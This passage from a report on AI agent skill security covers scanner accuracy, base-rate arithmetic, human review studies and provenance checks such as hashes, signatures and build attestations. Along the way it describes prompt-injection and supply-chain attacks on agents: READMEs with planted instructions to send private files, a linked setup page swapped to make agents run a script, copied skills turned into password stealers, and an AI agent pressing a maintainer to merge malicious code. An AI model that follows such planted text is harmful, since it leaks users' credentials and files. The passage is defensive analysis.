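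Published false alarm rates vary so much partly because studies use different harmless skills and settings. On SkillTrustBench, a collection that several of these studies use, *SkillSentry* measured a rate of 53.7 per cent for Cisco's scanner with a language model, while *SkillSecurer* quotes 84.0 per cent from the benchmark's own report. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports that its trained detector flagged only 1.8 per cent of 338 harmless skills from SkillTrustBench, but 9 per cent of 83 from another collection. On a third collection, made of very short template skills, the detector gave every harmless skill a score of at least 0.998, where 1 appears to mean certainly malicious.

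### Why scanners disagree

Two studies of ClawHub show why a registry can't discard false alarms by blocking only the skills that two scanners both flag. That approach relies on the scanners making mistakes on different skills.

Xiong and Zhang examined 61,990 skills that three scanners had all checked by 22 June 2026: a model-based scanner, a set of static rules and VirusTotal. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, or 39 per cent, and all three flagged only 446. Most flags were mild, as the model-based scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

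To find out which flags were right, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose exact files they still had. Only 276 qualified, because the current version had to match a copy archived in March. Two reviewers with five and seven years of experience labelled 180 of these without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They judged that 69 needed a person's attention. The rates below, which Xiong and Zhang weighted to represent all 276, measure agreement with those labels:

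| Scanner | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static rules | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag. These precision figures look respectable because the reviewers counted anything that warranted a closer look, such as a privacy or financial risk, and more than a third of the sample met that standard. Precision for malicious skills alone would be far lower. The reviewers also thought that about 24 per cent of the skills that no scanner flagged needed attention.

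*ClawHub Security Signals* attributes the scanners' disagreement to what each one inspects. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, while SkillSpector looks mainly for instructions that claim too much authority. In the 31 May snapshot, at least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of 67,453 skills, and 82 per cent of those were flagged by only one.

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious in its final verdicts, and SkillSpector flagged 14. VirusTotal flagged 13 per cent of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub judged suspicious, and SkillSpector flagged 75 per cent.

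Blocking a skill only when all three scanners flagged it would have stopped at most 14 of the 206. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would have stopped 156 of them, along with 15,273 skills that ClawHub judged clean. Both counts depend on ClawHub's own model-based verdicts being correct.

### Flagged skills checked against their repositories

Scanners usually check a skill by itself, although many skills belong to a larger software project that explains what they do. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested whether checking the project could clear skills that scanners had flagged. They collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8 per cent of the skills on ClawHub, 23 per cent on skills.sh and 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory.

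The researchers found 8,153 skills in GitHub repositories that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based check had rated as serious risks. They picked 3,000 at random and managed to download the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with the project's description and a few of its code files. Only 15 of the 2,887 skills (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious.

That doesn't show that 99.5 per cent of the alarms were false. The researchers counted a case as suspicious when the skill fitted its repository but the repository looked bad and wasn't a security tool. This seems to leave out malicious skills added to unrelated projects. The model also read at most three code files from each repository, and only about the first 100 lines of each. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who controls the repository can write a convincing description to go with the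 skill.

Two reviewers checked only 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. This is good evidence that most alarms were false, but the reviewers might have got the same result even if 15 per cent were real.

The check costs about one cent per skill, so a registry could run it on everything its scanners flag. It works only when there is a repository to read, so the researchers had to leave out ClawHub, which hosts uploaded skills itself.

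### Why honest skills look malicious

Yang and colleagues read through the detectors' mistakes and found several causes. Some detectors flag a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needs it. Others treat a security flaw or a gap in the documentation as a sign of malice. Some rules match single words, so an ordinary use of "ignore" can count as an attempt to override the agent's instructions. A detector may also treat a file that it couldn't fully inspect as evidence against the skill.

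The first cause is the hardest to remove because many useful skills handle secrets. For example, a skill that searches a paid database of research papers reads the user's access key from an environment variable and sends it to the database to identify the subscriber. A skill that steals keys also reads a key and sends it to a server, so a rule that looks for a key being read and a network request will flag both. To tell them apart, a scanner has to know which service issued the key and who runs the server.

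The company K-Dense publishes 163 skills for scientific research, and *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports an August scan of them that used Claude Opus 5. The scanner rated 147 skills safe and recorded 34 critical findings in 11 others. Of those findings, 28 came from three rules that fire when a skill both reads an environment variable and uses the network. K-Dense had investigated the 33 critical findings from an earlier scan, in July, and concluded that all were false alarms. The company was judging its own skills, but it publishes the findings and its reasoning, and it records one finding from another rule as genuine and since fixed.

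One of K-Dense's skills, research-lookup, is also among the five false alarms from Truong-Le and colleagues' combined system. The skill sends a key to the service it uses and tells the user to install a program by downloading and immediately running the vendor's script. Its sandbox score was below the threshold for a malicious verdict, but its final score was 92 out of 100. The report describes the installation step as harmless in one finding and as an attack in another. Running a downloaded script is risky even when the vendor is honest, so a cautious reviewer might have objected too.

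Scanners can even flag a skill for telling an agent to be careful. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studied instructions that loosen or tighten a person's control over the agent. It found that 23 to 29 per cent of the flags from Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector were for instructions that tighten control, such as a requirement to ask before acting. The share fell to 13 per cent for Cisco's scanner with its language model switched on. Much of the problem came from asking whether the skill was malicious. When the researchers instead asked the same model directly whether an instruction loosened control, it scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines detection rate and precision, compared with 0.36 for the best scanner configuration.

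Adjusting the threshold can't always separate honest skills from malicious ones. When Trail of Bits ran Cisco's scanner, the helper script in Anthropic's office-document skills got a medium rating, while the malicious skill with the innocent explanation got nothing above low. A company that set the threshold low enough to block the malicious skill would block Anthropic's skills too.

A better approach is to check whether the task requires the suspicious behaviour. *SkillSentry* runs the task in a sandbox with and without the skill. If an effect, such as a message to an outside server, occurs only with the skill on and the advertised task doesn't need it, the detector counts it against the skill. According to the paper, the detector flagged very few harmless skills.

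### What the rates mean for 10,000 skills

The number of false alarms depends on the number of harmless skills, and nearly all skills are harmless. The base rate, meaning the share that is malicious before any check, therefore has a large effect on precision. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

If a registry receives 10,000 skills and 1 per cent are malicious, 100 are malicious and 9,900 are harmless. At the rates in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, Cisco's default settings would catch 91 of the malicious skills and flag 5,445 harmless ones, so only 1.6 per cent of the flags would be correct. The combined system would catch 85 malicious skills and flag 825 harmless ones, so about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

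If a person spends ten minutes on each flagged skill, reviewing the default scanner's flags takes about 923 hours and reviewing the combined system's takes about 152. Reading all 10,000 skills would take 1,667 hours, so the default scanner saves less than half the reading, while the combined system cuts it to about four weeks for one reviewer. The combined system would also miss six more attacks, if the small difference in detection rates isn't due to chance.

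The 1 per cent is an assumption, and real counts differ widely. Koi found 12 per cent on ClawHub in February. ClawHub's own verdicts put the share at 0.3 per cent at the end of May. Yang and colleagues cite a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16 per cent, and even that may be too high, since they could confirm only 95 of the 157 when they checked the labels themselves. The table applies the same error rates to each of these:

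| Malicious skills in 10,000 | System | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Cisco, default | 1,092 | 4,840 | 18% | 989 |
| 1,200 | Combined | 1,020 | 733 | 58% | 292 |
| 100 | Cisco, default | 91 | 5,445 | 1.6% | 923 |
| 100 | Combined | 85 | 825 | 9.3% | 152 |
| 30 | Cisco, default | 27 | 5,484 | 0.5% | 918 |
| 30 | Combined | 26 | 831 | 3.0% | 143 |
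| 16 | Cisco, default | 15 | 5,491 | 0.3% | 918 |
| 16 | Combined | 14 | 832 | 1.6% | 141 |

As the share of malicious skills falls below 1 per cent, reviewers find fewer of them but have almost as much to review, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. With 100 malicious skills in the batch, reviewers spend about ten hours for each one the default scanner finds. With 16, they spend about 63 hours, or about ten with the combined system. A reviewer who sees one real attack in several hundred flags may start to approve flagged skills out of habit.

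If no human reviews the scanner's decisions, the registry either rejects 5,445 harmless skills and admits nine malicious ones, or rejects 825 and admits 15. The 825 is based on a small sample and could be anywhere from about 350 to 1,800. Even at 350, hundreds of honest authors would have no one to appeal to.

When 1 per cent of skills are malicious, a scanner that catches 85 per cent of them can flag no more than about one in 116 harmless skills if half of its flags are to be correct. When 0.16 per cent are malicious, the limit is about one in 730. Few detectors have reported rates near even the easier target. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that its detector flagged 1.13 per cent of harmless skills and caught 76.9 per cent of malicious ones in a test set that was 9.1 per cent malicious. In the batch of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, it would catch 77 and raise 112 false alarms, for about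 31 hours of review.

That would be manageable if the rate held on the registry's own listings, but *SkillScreen*'s results differed fivefold between two collections, which is a reason to check first. A registry could have people read a random sample of its skills and then run the scanner on the ones they find harmless. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent would require the scanner to flag none of about 300 harmless skills. At ten minutes each, reading those 300 would take 50 hours.

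## What human reviewers catch and miss

Having people check what scanners flag only helps if they recognise an attack when they read one. Two user studies from 2026 suggest that people often don't, even with technical training. But participants in both studies had been given another task, and experiments on code review show that people find far more security flaws when asked to look for them.

### People who weren't looking for attacks

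*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 READMEs, the documents that explain how to install and use a piece of software. The READMEs came from real projects, with added instructions telling an agent to send a private file to an outsider. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, sent the file in up to 85 per cent of trials.

The researchers then recruited 15 people from a European university, mostly graduate students in technical subjects, and gave each of them three of the altered READMEs. The task was to point out sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing to make the document clearer or more complete. Nobody identified the planted instructions as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 completed questionnaires, participants reported nothing abnormal. In 18 they mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing, and in three they expressed vague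 unease without pointing to the planted text.

With only 15 participants, zero detections is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 18 per cent. Two people had also checked that each planted passage looked plausible in its document, so a cruder attack might have stood out.

Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, tested 21 people who write software with ChatGPT, mostly graduate students with security training. Each completed two small programming tasks, one to store and display website comments and one to encrypt messages. The researchers had manipulated ChatGPT to put a security flaw in the code for each task. Ten of the 13 participants whose ChatGPT was manipulated through a malicious browser plugin submitted code with both flaws, as did 7 of the 8 whose account settings were altered.

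Only two of the 21 participants reported anything odd. One still submitted flawed code. The other, whose code was clean, thought some text had been left over from a previous participant. The three plugin users who avoided at least one flaw may not have spotted it either, since the plugin sometimes failed and left ChatGPT's original code in place. No group used ChatGPT without interference, so it isn't clear how many flaws participants would have submitted anyway.

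Programming expertise made little difference to how many flaws people missed (a correlation of −0.14). People who said they had considered that ChatGPT's code might be malicious tended to miss fewer (−0.44). The researchers compared nine factors across only 21 people, so the second result could be due to chance.

Both studies measured whether people notice an attack while thinking about something else, which is roughly the position of a user who skims SKILL.md before installing a skill. A Trail of Bits employee, by contrast, reads every line of a hook because it might be hostile. The studies are a good reason to doubt that ordinary users protect themselves by reading, but they provide little evidence about trained reviewers doing a security review. Kao and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants to look for attacks, because that would have raised the detection rate. They suggest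 a security-focused version as a next step.

### Reviewers who were asked to look

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 150 participants reviewed code that contained vulnerabilities. Of these participants, 71 per cent reported at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

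An organisation can therefore get a large benefit with almost no effort by telling reviewers that they are looking for attacks. A checklist like the one for Tenable's Exchange may still be worth having because it makes reviews more uniform and leaves a record, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that it would help reviewers find more flaws.

Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities even when asked to look for them. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) reports on 30 developers hired to review a small web application for security. None found all the confirmed vulnerabilities, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so human review involves much the same trade-off as scanning.

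The amount of code matters too. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small and two larger code changes with planted defects. They were significantly more effective on the small change. Reviewers with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, were better at finding defects spread over several places in the code, but working memory hardly mattered for other defects.

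A malicious skill can split its attack between SKILL.md and a script. A program like SCS can trace the attack from one file to the other without relying on memory, as a human reviewer must, and it does so just as well in a skill with forty files as in one with two.

These experiments used program code, and the flaws resembled honest mistakes. Reviewing a skill also means judging prose, which most developers have never had to do for security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security company Ox Security found prompt injection or tampered tool descriptions in 26 per cent of the skills it flagged as suspicious, and found none that ran code on installation. Reviewers who go straight to the scripts, as their training suggests, would be looking in the wrong place for many of these problems.

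### What the reviewer sees on the page

A person can read carefully and still miss an instruction because the screen doesn't show it. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), part of a series in which the company analysed 35,878 AI agent skills, describes this problem. Skill authors write SKILL.md in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses simple marks for headings, lists and links. A registry's website turns this into a formatted page, which may not display everything in the file. The agent usually gets the raw text, so someone who reads the web page and approves the skill may have approved a shorter document than the one the agent will follow.

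Reviewers can be misled even when they read the raw text, because unsafe code can look almost identical to safe code on screen, as Ryu and colleagues point out. With their browser plugin, the code participants pasted was different from the code ChatGPT had shown them. Reading ChatGPT's answer closely wouldn't have helped, but rereading the code after pasting it might have. Trail of Bits found that one of its test skills, which got past both of ClawHub's checks, would also have been easy for a person to overlook on ClawHub's page.

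Reviewers can catch most hidden text by reading the exact files that the agent will load, in an editor that displays every character. A program can do this more reliably by comparing the raw file with the formatted page and listing any text missing from the page. It can list all such text without determining whether it is malicious, because honest publishers rarely need text that only the agent can see.

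Reviewers can't read the source code of some dependencies, such as compiled programs and MCP servers that run on the publisher's own machines. Ox Security found that 67 per cent of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so nobody outside could check the code. Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't make clear whether that share covers all the servers or only the suspicious ones. Ox also found a source owner for only 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of npm packages. For the other MCP servers, a reviewer can't read the code or find out who is responsible for it, so the only sound decision left is whether to do without the server.

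### Two maintainers

Human reviewers can consider whether a publisher deserves trust, but the xz-utils case shows that they can get this badly wrong. xz-utils is a set of compression programs that most versions of Linux include. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project, while other accounts complained to its maintainer, Lasse Collin, that updates were too slow. Collin had little time for the project and gradually shared control with Jia Tan. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that would have let whoever held the right key run commands on affected computers through their remote login service.

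A reviewer who asked the usual questions about the publisher of the backdoored XZ Utils releases would have got good answers, because Jia Tan had done more than two years of competent, public work on the project. Reading the files would also have been hard, because much of the malicious material was in files that people can't read as text. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 by investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He published his findings before the backdoor reached most stable versions of Linux.

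Andres Freund found the xz Utils backdoor by noticing a half-second delay in running software, not by reviewing code before approval. His discovery was closer to a sandbox trial, and it depended on him happening to care about so small a delay. An approval process can't assume that its reviewers will include someone like him.

In the second case, from tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an AI agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, and he refused. A maintainer can refuse code he doesn't want without proving that it is malicious, while a scanner set to block malicious files can block a file only if it detects something wrong with it.

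One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers resist persuasion. Persuasion also takes much less effort when an agent does it. Jia Tan spent years on one project, but an agent could approach many maintainers at once, and the attacker needs only one of them to give in. If each maintainer had a 99 per cent chance of refusing, an attacker who approached 69 would have an even chance of success.

Some maintainers accept such code without any pressure. The maintainers of a skill marketplace with about 36,000 GitHub stars merged a test skill from the security company AIR after a few days, according to The Hacker News (2026). Attackers can also take over a trusted person's identity. *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, an article on the Dutch technology site ID.nl, describes a campaign named TrojanPony that spreads altered copies of well-known skills and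 plugins. On 26 November, AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. Twenty of them belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so recognising the developer's name would not have shown a reviewer that the files were safe.

### Rare attacks and green results

People also get worse at finding things when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when 10 per cent did, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. The tools were equally hard to see in each case, but people who had found nothing in a long run of pictures gave up on each one sooner.

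Looking for a tool in a picture is much simpler than reading a skill, so the exact figures won't carry over. But about 1 per cent of the skills in ClawHub's April count were malicious, the same share as in the worst of the three conditions. A person reading the whole registry would be in that condition, and so would one reviewing the flags from Cisco's default settings, of which about 1.6 per cent would be correct. About 9 per cent of the flags from Truong-Le and colleagues' combined system would be correct, which is close to the middle condition. A scanner with fewer false alarms may therefore improve its reviewers' accuracy as well as save them time.

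Reviewers also miss more when they are tired. SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco and advises reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes and to cover no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The advice is based on ordinary working records, not a controlled experiment, but it fits the result for small changes in the study by Baum and colleagues. A registry that gives one reviewer several hundred flags to check goes against this advice.

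Passing a scan can also make a reviewer less careful with an extension. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with a computer aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time. Students with the same instruments but no aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events.

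One of the TrojanPony skills was still listed in a public directory when the researchers examined it, with a green PASS label from each of three automated security services. Scanners that look for the same signs can easily miss the same attack, so three passes are not necessarily three independent opinions. But a person who sees them before opening the skill feels much less need to read to the end.

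An organisation could counter this by having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the scanner's, as Xiong and Zhang's reviewers did. They then get less help from the scanner in finding suspicious passages, so this may work better for a few high-risk skills than for a long queue.

### Whether people and scanners make the same mistakes

Adding a human reviewer can make a gate better or worse, depending on what the person reads. Suppose a scanner misses 9 per cent of attacks, about the rate for Cisco's default settings in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. If a person reads only what the scanner flags and wrongly clears one real attack in ten, the share of attacks that get in rises to

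0.09 + 0.91 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18.

The reviewer has rescued many harmless skills but has doubled the number of missed attacks. To catch what the scanner missed, somebody has to read skills that it passed. If either the scanner or the reader can then block a skill, an attack gets in only when both miss it. With a scanner's miss rate s and a reader's miss rate p, the share that gets in lies between

max(0, s + p − 1) and min(s, p).

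If a scanner misses 9 per cent of attacks and a human reader misses half, together they could miss anywhere from none to 9 per cent. They miss none if the reader catches everything the scanner missed, and 9 per cent if the reader catches none of it. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would miss 4.5 per cent. Even a mediocre reader can therefore be valuable, provided the reader's mistakes differ from the scanner's.

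Kao and colleagues offer some evidence that they do, because they also ran automated checks on the same kind of README. They asked each language model whether the file was safe, in a prompt of two sentences. They also tried rule-based checks from a toolkit called LLM Guard. These are some of the results, as the share of files that each check flagged:

| Check | Clean READMEs | Instructions planted in the README | Instructions planted in a linked document |
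|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard, personal details | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Three of the models caught most of the instructions planted in the README, which none of the 15 people noticed. These models are now old, and the figures come in steps of ten points, which suggests small samples. The comparison was also unfair, because the models were asked whether the file was safe and the people were asked whether it was clear. Braz and colleagues' result suggests that this difference explains a good part of the gap. Still, a model that checks every file for safety does something most users won't.

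The models did much worse when the instructions were in a linked document. Nobody tested people on that version, but a person who reads only the README would also miss the instructions. Models and people make the same mistake in such cases because they are looking at the same incomplete material.

Human reviewers do better than scanners when the deciding fact is outside the files. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a small firm, Workloft, ran the rules in NVIDIA's SkillSpector over the skills on its own systems. The scanner advised against installing 15 of them. Almost all were official plugins from vendors whose tools the firm already used every day, including one for writing skills and one for writing hooks. Workloft's staff knew where the plugins came from, information the scanner didn't have. Etteib and colleagues' reviewers also had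 to judge purpose. They counted 80 skills separately as offensive tools, which can harm others but don't attack the person who installs them.

People are better than scanners at judging whether anyone needs a dependency, whether its access makes sense for a particular organisation, and whether somebody will answer for it if something goes wrong. The first two judgements hold up even when the publisher is lying. The third fails against an attacker who is patient or has stolen someone's account. For example, knowing the publisher would have led a reviewer to accept xz-utils.

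Scanners are better than human reviewers at reading everything, including text that a page doesn't display, and at following data from one file to another. Their performance also doesn't decline with repetition. People are particularly weak at finding rare attacks in long queues and at checking updates to plugins they have already approved several times.

Human reviewers and scanners are most likely to miss the same attack when it has a believable explanation. A person with only the files could not have checked the explanation in Trail of Bits' fourth skill any better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 could. Nobody has given people and scanners the same set of known malicious skills with the same instruction to look for attacks, so it is unknown how often both miss the same ones. Xiong and Zhang came closest, but they used their reviewers' own labels as the correct answers, so any attack that fooled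 both the reviewers and the scanners would have counted as a harmless skill.

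## Whether the approved version is the one that runs

A reviewer or scanner approves a dependency based on what it contains at the time, but an agent may use it months later. By then the files may have changed, or the same files may lead the agent to different material.

### What can change after approval

The package changes whenever its publisher releases an update. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks for plugin updates within ten minutes of starting a session and, if automatic updating is on, installs them in the background. The running session keeps the old versions, and the new ones load at the next launch even if no one has reviewed them.

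A skill's scripts may also install other software, such as a Python library. If a script doesn't name an exact version, it installs the newest one available that day, and that library may install others.

A web page that a skill tells the agent to read can also change at any time, and so can the answers from a remote MCP server. The problem is older than AI agents. *ClawHub Security Signals* cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found that the service behind a skill could change after approval.

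A different person can also start publishing under the same name. Publishers sell projects, abandon them, or have their access tokens stolen, as happened to a developer in the TrojanPony campaign.

### A linked page that AIR replaced

AIR tested the web-page route with a skill that the maintainers of a popular marketplace merged. The company published the results on 22 June 2026. The skill's stated purpose was to build a landing page for a brand using Stitch, a design tool from Google. After the merge, AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The Hacker News reported that Cisco's scanner, NVIDIA's scanner and the scanners on skills.sh all marked the skill safe.

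The skill's files contained nothing harmful. They included instructions for the agent to follow a setup guide at a web address that AIR controlled, which at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the messages to count the agents it had reached. A criminal could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

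AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and AIR used the same report to promote the skill marketplace it was launching. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the story against the pull request, review and skill file that remained on GitHub. The skill file was still public in September. It contained no harmful command, and its links led to an address that didn't belong to Google. GitHub's records can't show how many agents fetched the replaced page.

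Hoppe argues that an honest author could have written every instruction in the skill, and that only the address was wrong. Although he thinks anyone who didn't already know where Google hosts Stitch had no chance of noticing, a reviewer who listed every outside address and looked up its owner would probably have caught this one. But the same check would pass a link to an honest company's page, which can also change later. A scanner that followed the link before AIR made the switch would have found the real Stitch documentation.

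### Copied skills that turned malicious

Criminals used a similar delay in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign against users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July someone copied Paperclip's entire repository, including its skills, to an organisation with a nearly identical name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, and one showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the originals.

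On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. That day the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list, with about 46,600 installs across six of them. By 2 August the total had passed 1.7 million. The number of victims is unknown because the total counts installs, not people, and many of the skills referred to one another.

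The companies behind skills.sh and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Removing a listing doesn't delete installed copies, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users have to delete those themselves. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers were keeping for later use.

A careful reviewer who read the skill files on 5 July would have found nothing wrong. Users who then pinned the skill to that version would have avoided the malicious files that later arrived as an update under the same name. Pinning wouldn't have helped anyone who first installed the skill on 12 July.

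### What each provenance check proves

Provenance checks are used to determine whether the files are the same ones that somebody approved and where they came from. There are four common kinds.

**Content hash.** The hash that scanners use to look up known malware can also show whether a file has changed. If H is the hash function, x the approved files and y the files about to run, the check is

H(y) = H(x).

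Comparing the hash of the installed file with that of the approved file shows, for all practical purposes, whether they are the same. With SHA-256, a common hash function, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file that matches an approved one, or about 2¹²⁸ to prepare a matching pair in advance. The hash doesn't identify the author, and the user has to get the expected value from somewhere the attacker can't edit.

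Skills CLI, the installer for skills.sh, leaves the folder where npm puts installed packages out of its hash of a project's copy of a skill, so a matching hash doesn't show whether those packages have changed. It hashes the path and contents of all the other files, so renaming one changes the hash.

**Pinned commit.** Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the name and contents of every file in the repository, so pinning to a commit fixes all of them. Git's usual hash, SHA-1, is weaker than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, although Git now detects that kind of attack. A release tag such as "v1.2.0" is only a label, which a repository's owner can normally move to another commit. GitHub (2026) offers immutable releases, whose contents even an administrator can't alter, so pinning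 to one of those tags is much safer than pinning to an ordinary one.

**Publisher's signature.** The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* warns that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe". It tells publishers to scan the whole skill, resolve or accept the findings, and complete a document describing the skill before signing the folder. The verification tool can ignore files that the signature doesn't cover, although an agent could still read them. NVIDIA recommends strict checking for production releases.

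A signature also differs from a verified account name on a registry. According to NVIDIA, many registries can identify who uploaded a file, but far fewer let users verify the file itself after downloading it.

A **build attestation** is a signed statement naming the repository, commit and automated workflow that produced a package. Sigstore, the signing service described earlier, can issue a short-lived certificate to a workflow, so the publisher has no long-term key to lose. In the verification guide for clickwork, a small software project, the user enters the workflow and release tag they expect, and verification fails if the certificate names anything else.

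SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust such statements. At its first build level, a package has a record of how the publisher built it. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. At the third, the service also isolates each build, so the publisher's build steps can't reach the signing key and forge the record.

An attestation can correctly name the repository and workflow that published a package even if the package wasn't built from the repository's code. Zenity found that the attacker in the Paperclip campaign had also published a Python package from a repository with harmless-looking code. Instead of building the package from that code, the publishing workflow released a file that the attacker had supplied separately. An attestation for that package could still have been accurate, so a user would have had to read the workflow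 or compare the package with the source to discover the trick.

The checks respond differently to changes after approval:

| What happens after approval | Pinned hash or commit | Publisher's signature | Build attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases an update | The old version stays | The new version passes | The new version passes |
| Someone alters the files on a download site | The check fails | The check fails | The check fails |
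| A thief takes over the publisher's repository and releases a new version | The old version stays | The check fails, unless the thief also has the signing key | The new version passes if it comes from the usual workflow |
| A web page that the skill reads changes | The check passes | The check passes | The check passes |

Signatures and attestations also depend on the user knowing whose name to expect. The look-alike organisation could have validly signed the copied Paperclip skills, and a signature from Jia Tan on the backdoored xz-utils would have been valid.

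### What installers and registries support

People who install skills can already pin them, but they usually have to ask for it. GitHub's installer, gh skill, launched as a public preview in April 2026 and can pin a skill to a tag or a commit. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, if the user doesn't specify a version, the command installs the latest release, or the newest commit if the repository has no releases. ClawHub's installer also installs the latest version by default. OpenClaw's *CLI* describes a command that freezes an installed skill, even against forced updates, and can record the reason.

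In Claude Code, the owner of a plugin catalogue can pin each plugin to a commit, as Anthropic does for its community marketplace. Anthropic says users can tie the catalogue to a branch or tag, but not to a commit. The pin therefore protects users from changes by a plugin's author, but the catalogue's owner can still point the entry at a different commit. A catalogue can also list a plugin as a zip file, an npm package or the output of a command that runs on the user's machine, according to Anthropic. A reviewer can't fully approve a command's output in advance, since it may be different each time.

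Skills CLI records less. Its lock files list the installed skills with a hash of each skill's folder, and for user-wide skills the installer compares that hash with the source to detect updates. But the files don't record which commit a skill came from, according to the documentation for skiletto, a separate installer that can import them. Skiletto can therefore only use the newest commit. A team could tell that a skill had changed since approval but couldn't recover the approved version from the lock file.

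GitHub's installer also compares folder hashes, and it records the source in SKILL.md so that the record travels with the skill. This helps with tracking updates, but anyone who can edit the skill can also edit the record. Adding the record changes the file, which would presumably make a strict signature check fail on the installed copy, so users should verify signatures before installing. Before an update, ClawHub's installer compares the local files with published versions and by default refuses to overwrite files that match none of them. For plugin packages, it also checks the SHA-256 hash of the download. These comparisons happen when someone installs or updates, so changes to the installed files can go unnoticed in between.

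Signing is less common, and at the end of May it was only a proposal in ClawHub's pipeline. Each skill published there now has a Skill Card listing its publisher, capabilities, scan findings and origin. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details instead of relying on the publisher's description. SkillLedger, an independent tool, advertises Sigstore signatures and SLSA provenance for skills, but these help only users whose installer checks them. GitHub says it doesn't verify the skills its command installs.

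### A signed skill that reads a web page

Suppose a company wants a skill that fills in travel expense claims. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to look up the current mileage rate on the publisher's website. The reviewer reads every file, opens the page, finds a table of rates and approves the skill. The company pins the skill to the reviewed commit. The publisher has signed the release and built it with a public workflow.

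Two months later, someone breaks into the website and adds text telling the agent to collect the user's saved passwords. Nothing in the skill's folder has changed, so when an employee next files a claim, the commit is still the approved one, the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the attestation names the right repository and workflow. Another scan of the folder would also come back clean. When the agent reads the page, the new text enters the same conversation as the skill's instructions, and the model may act on it.

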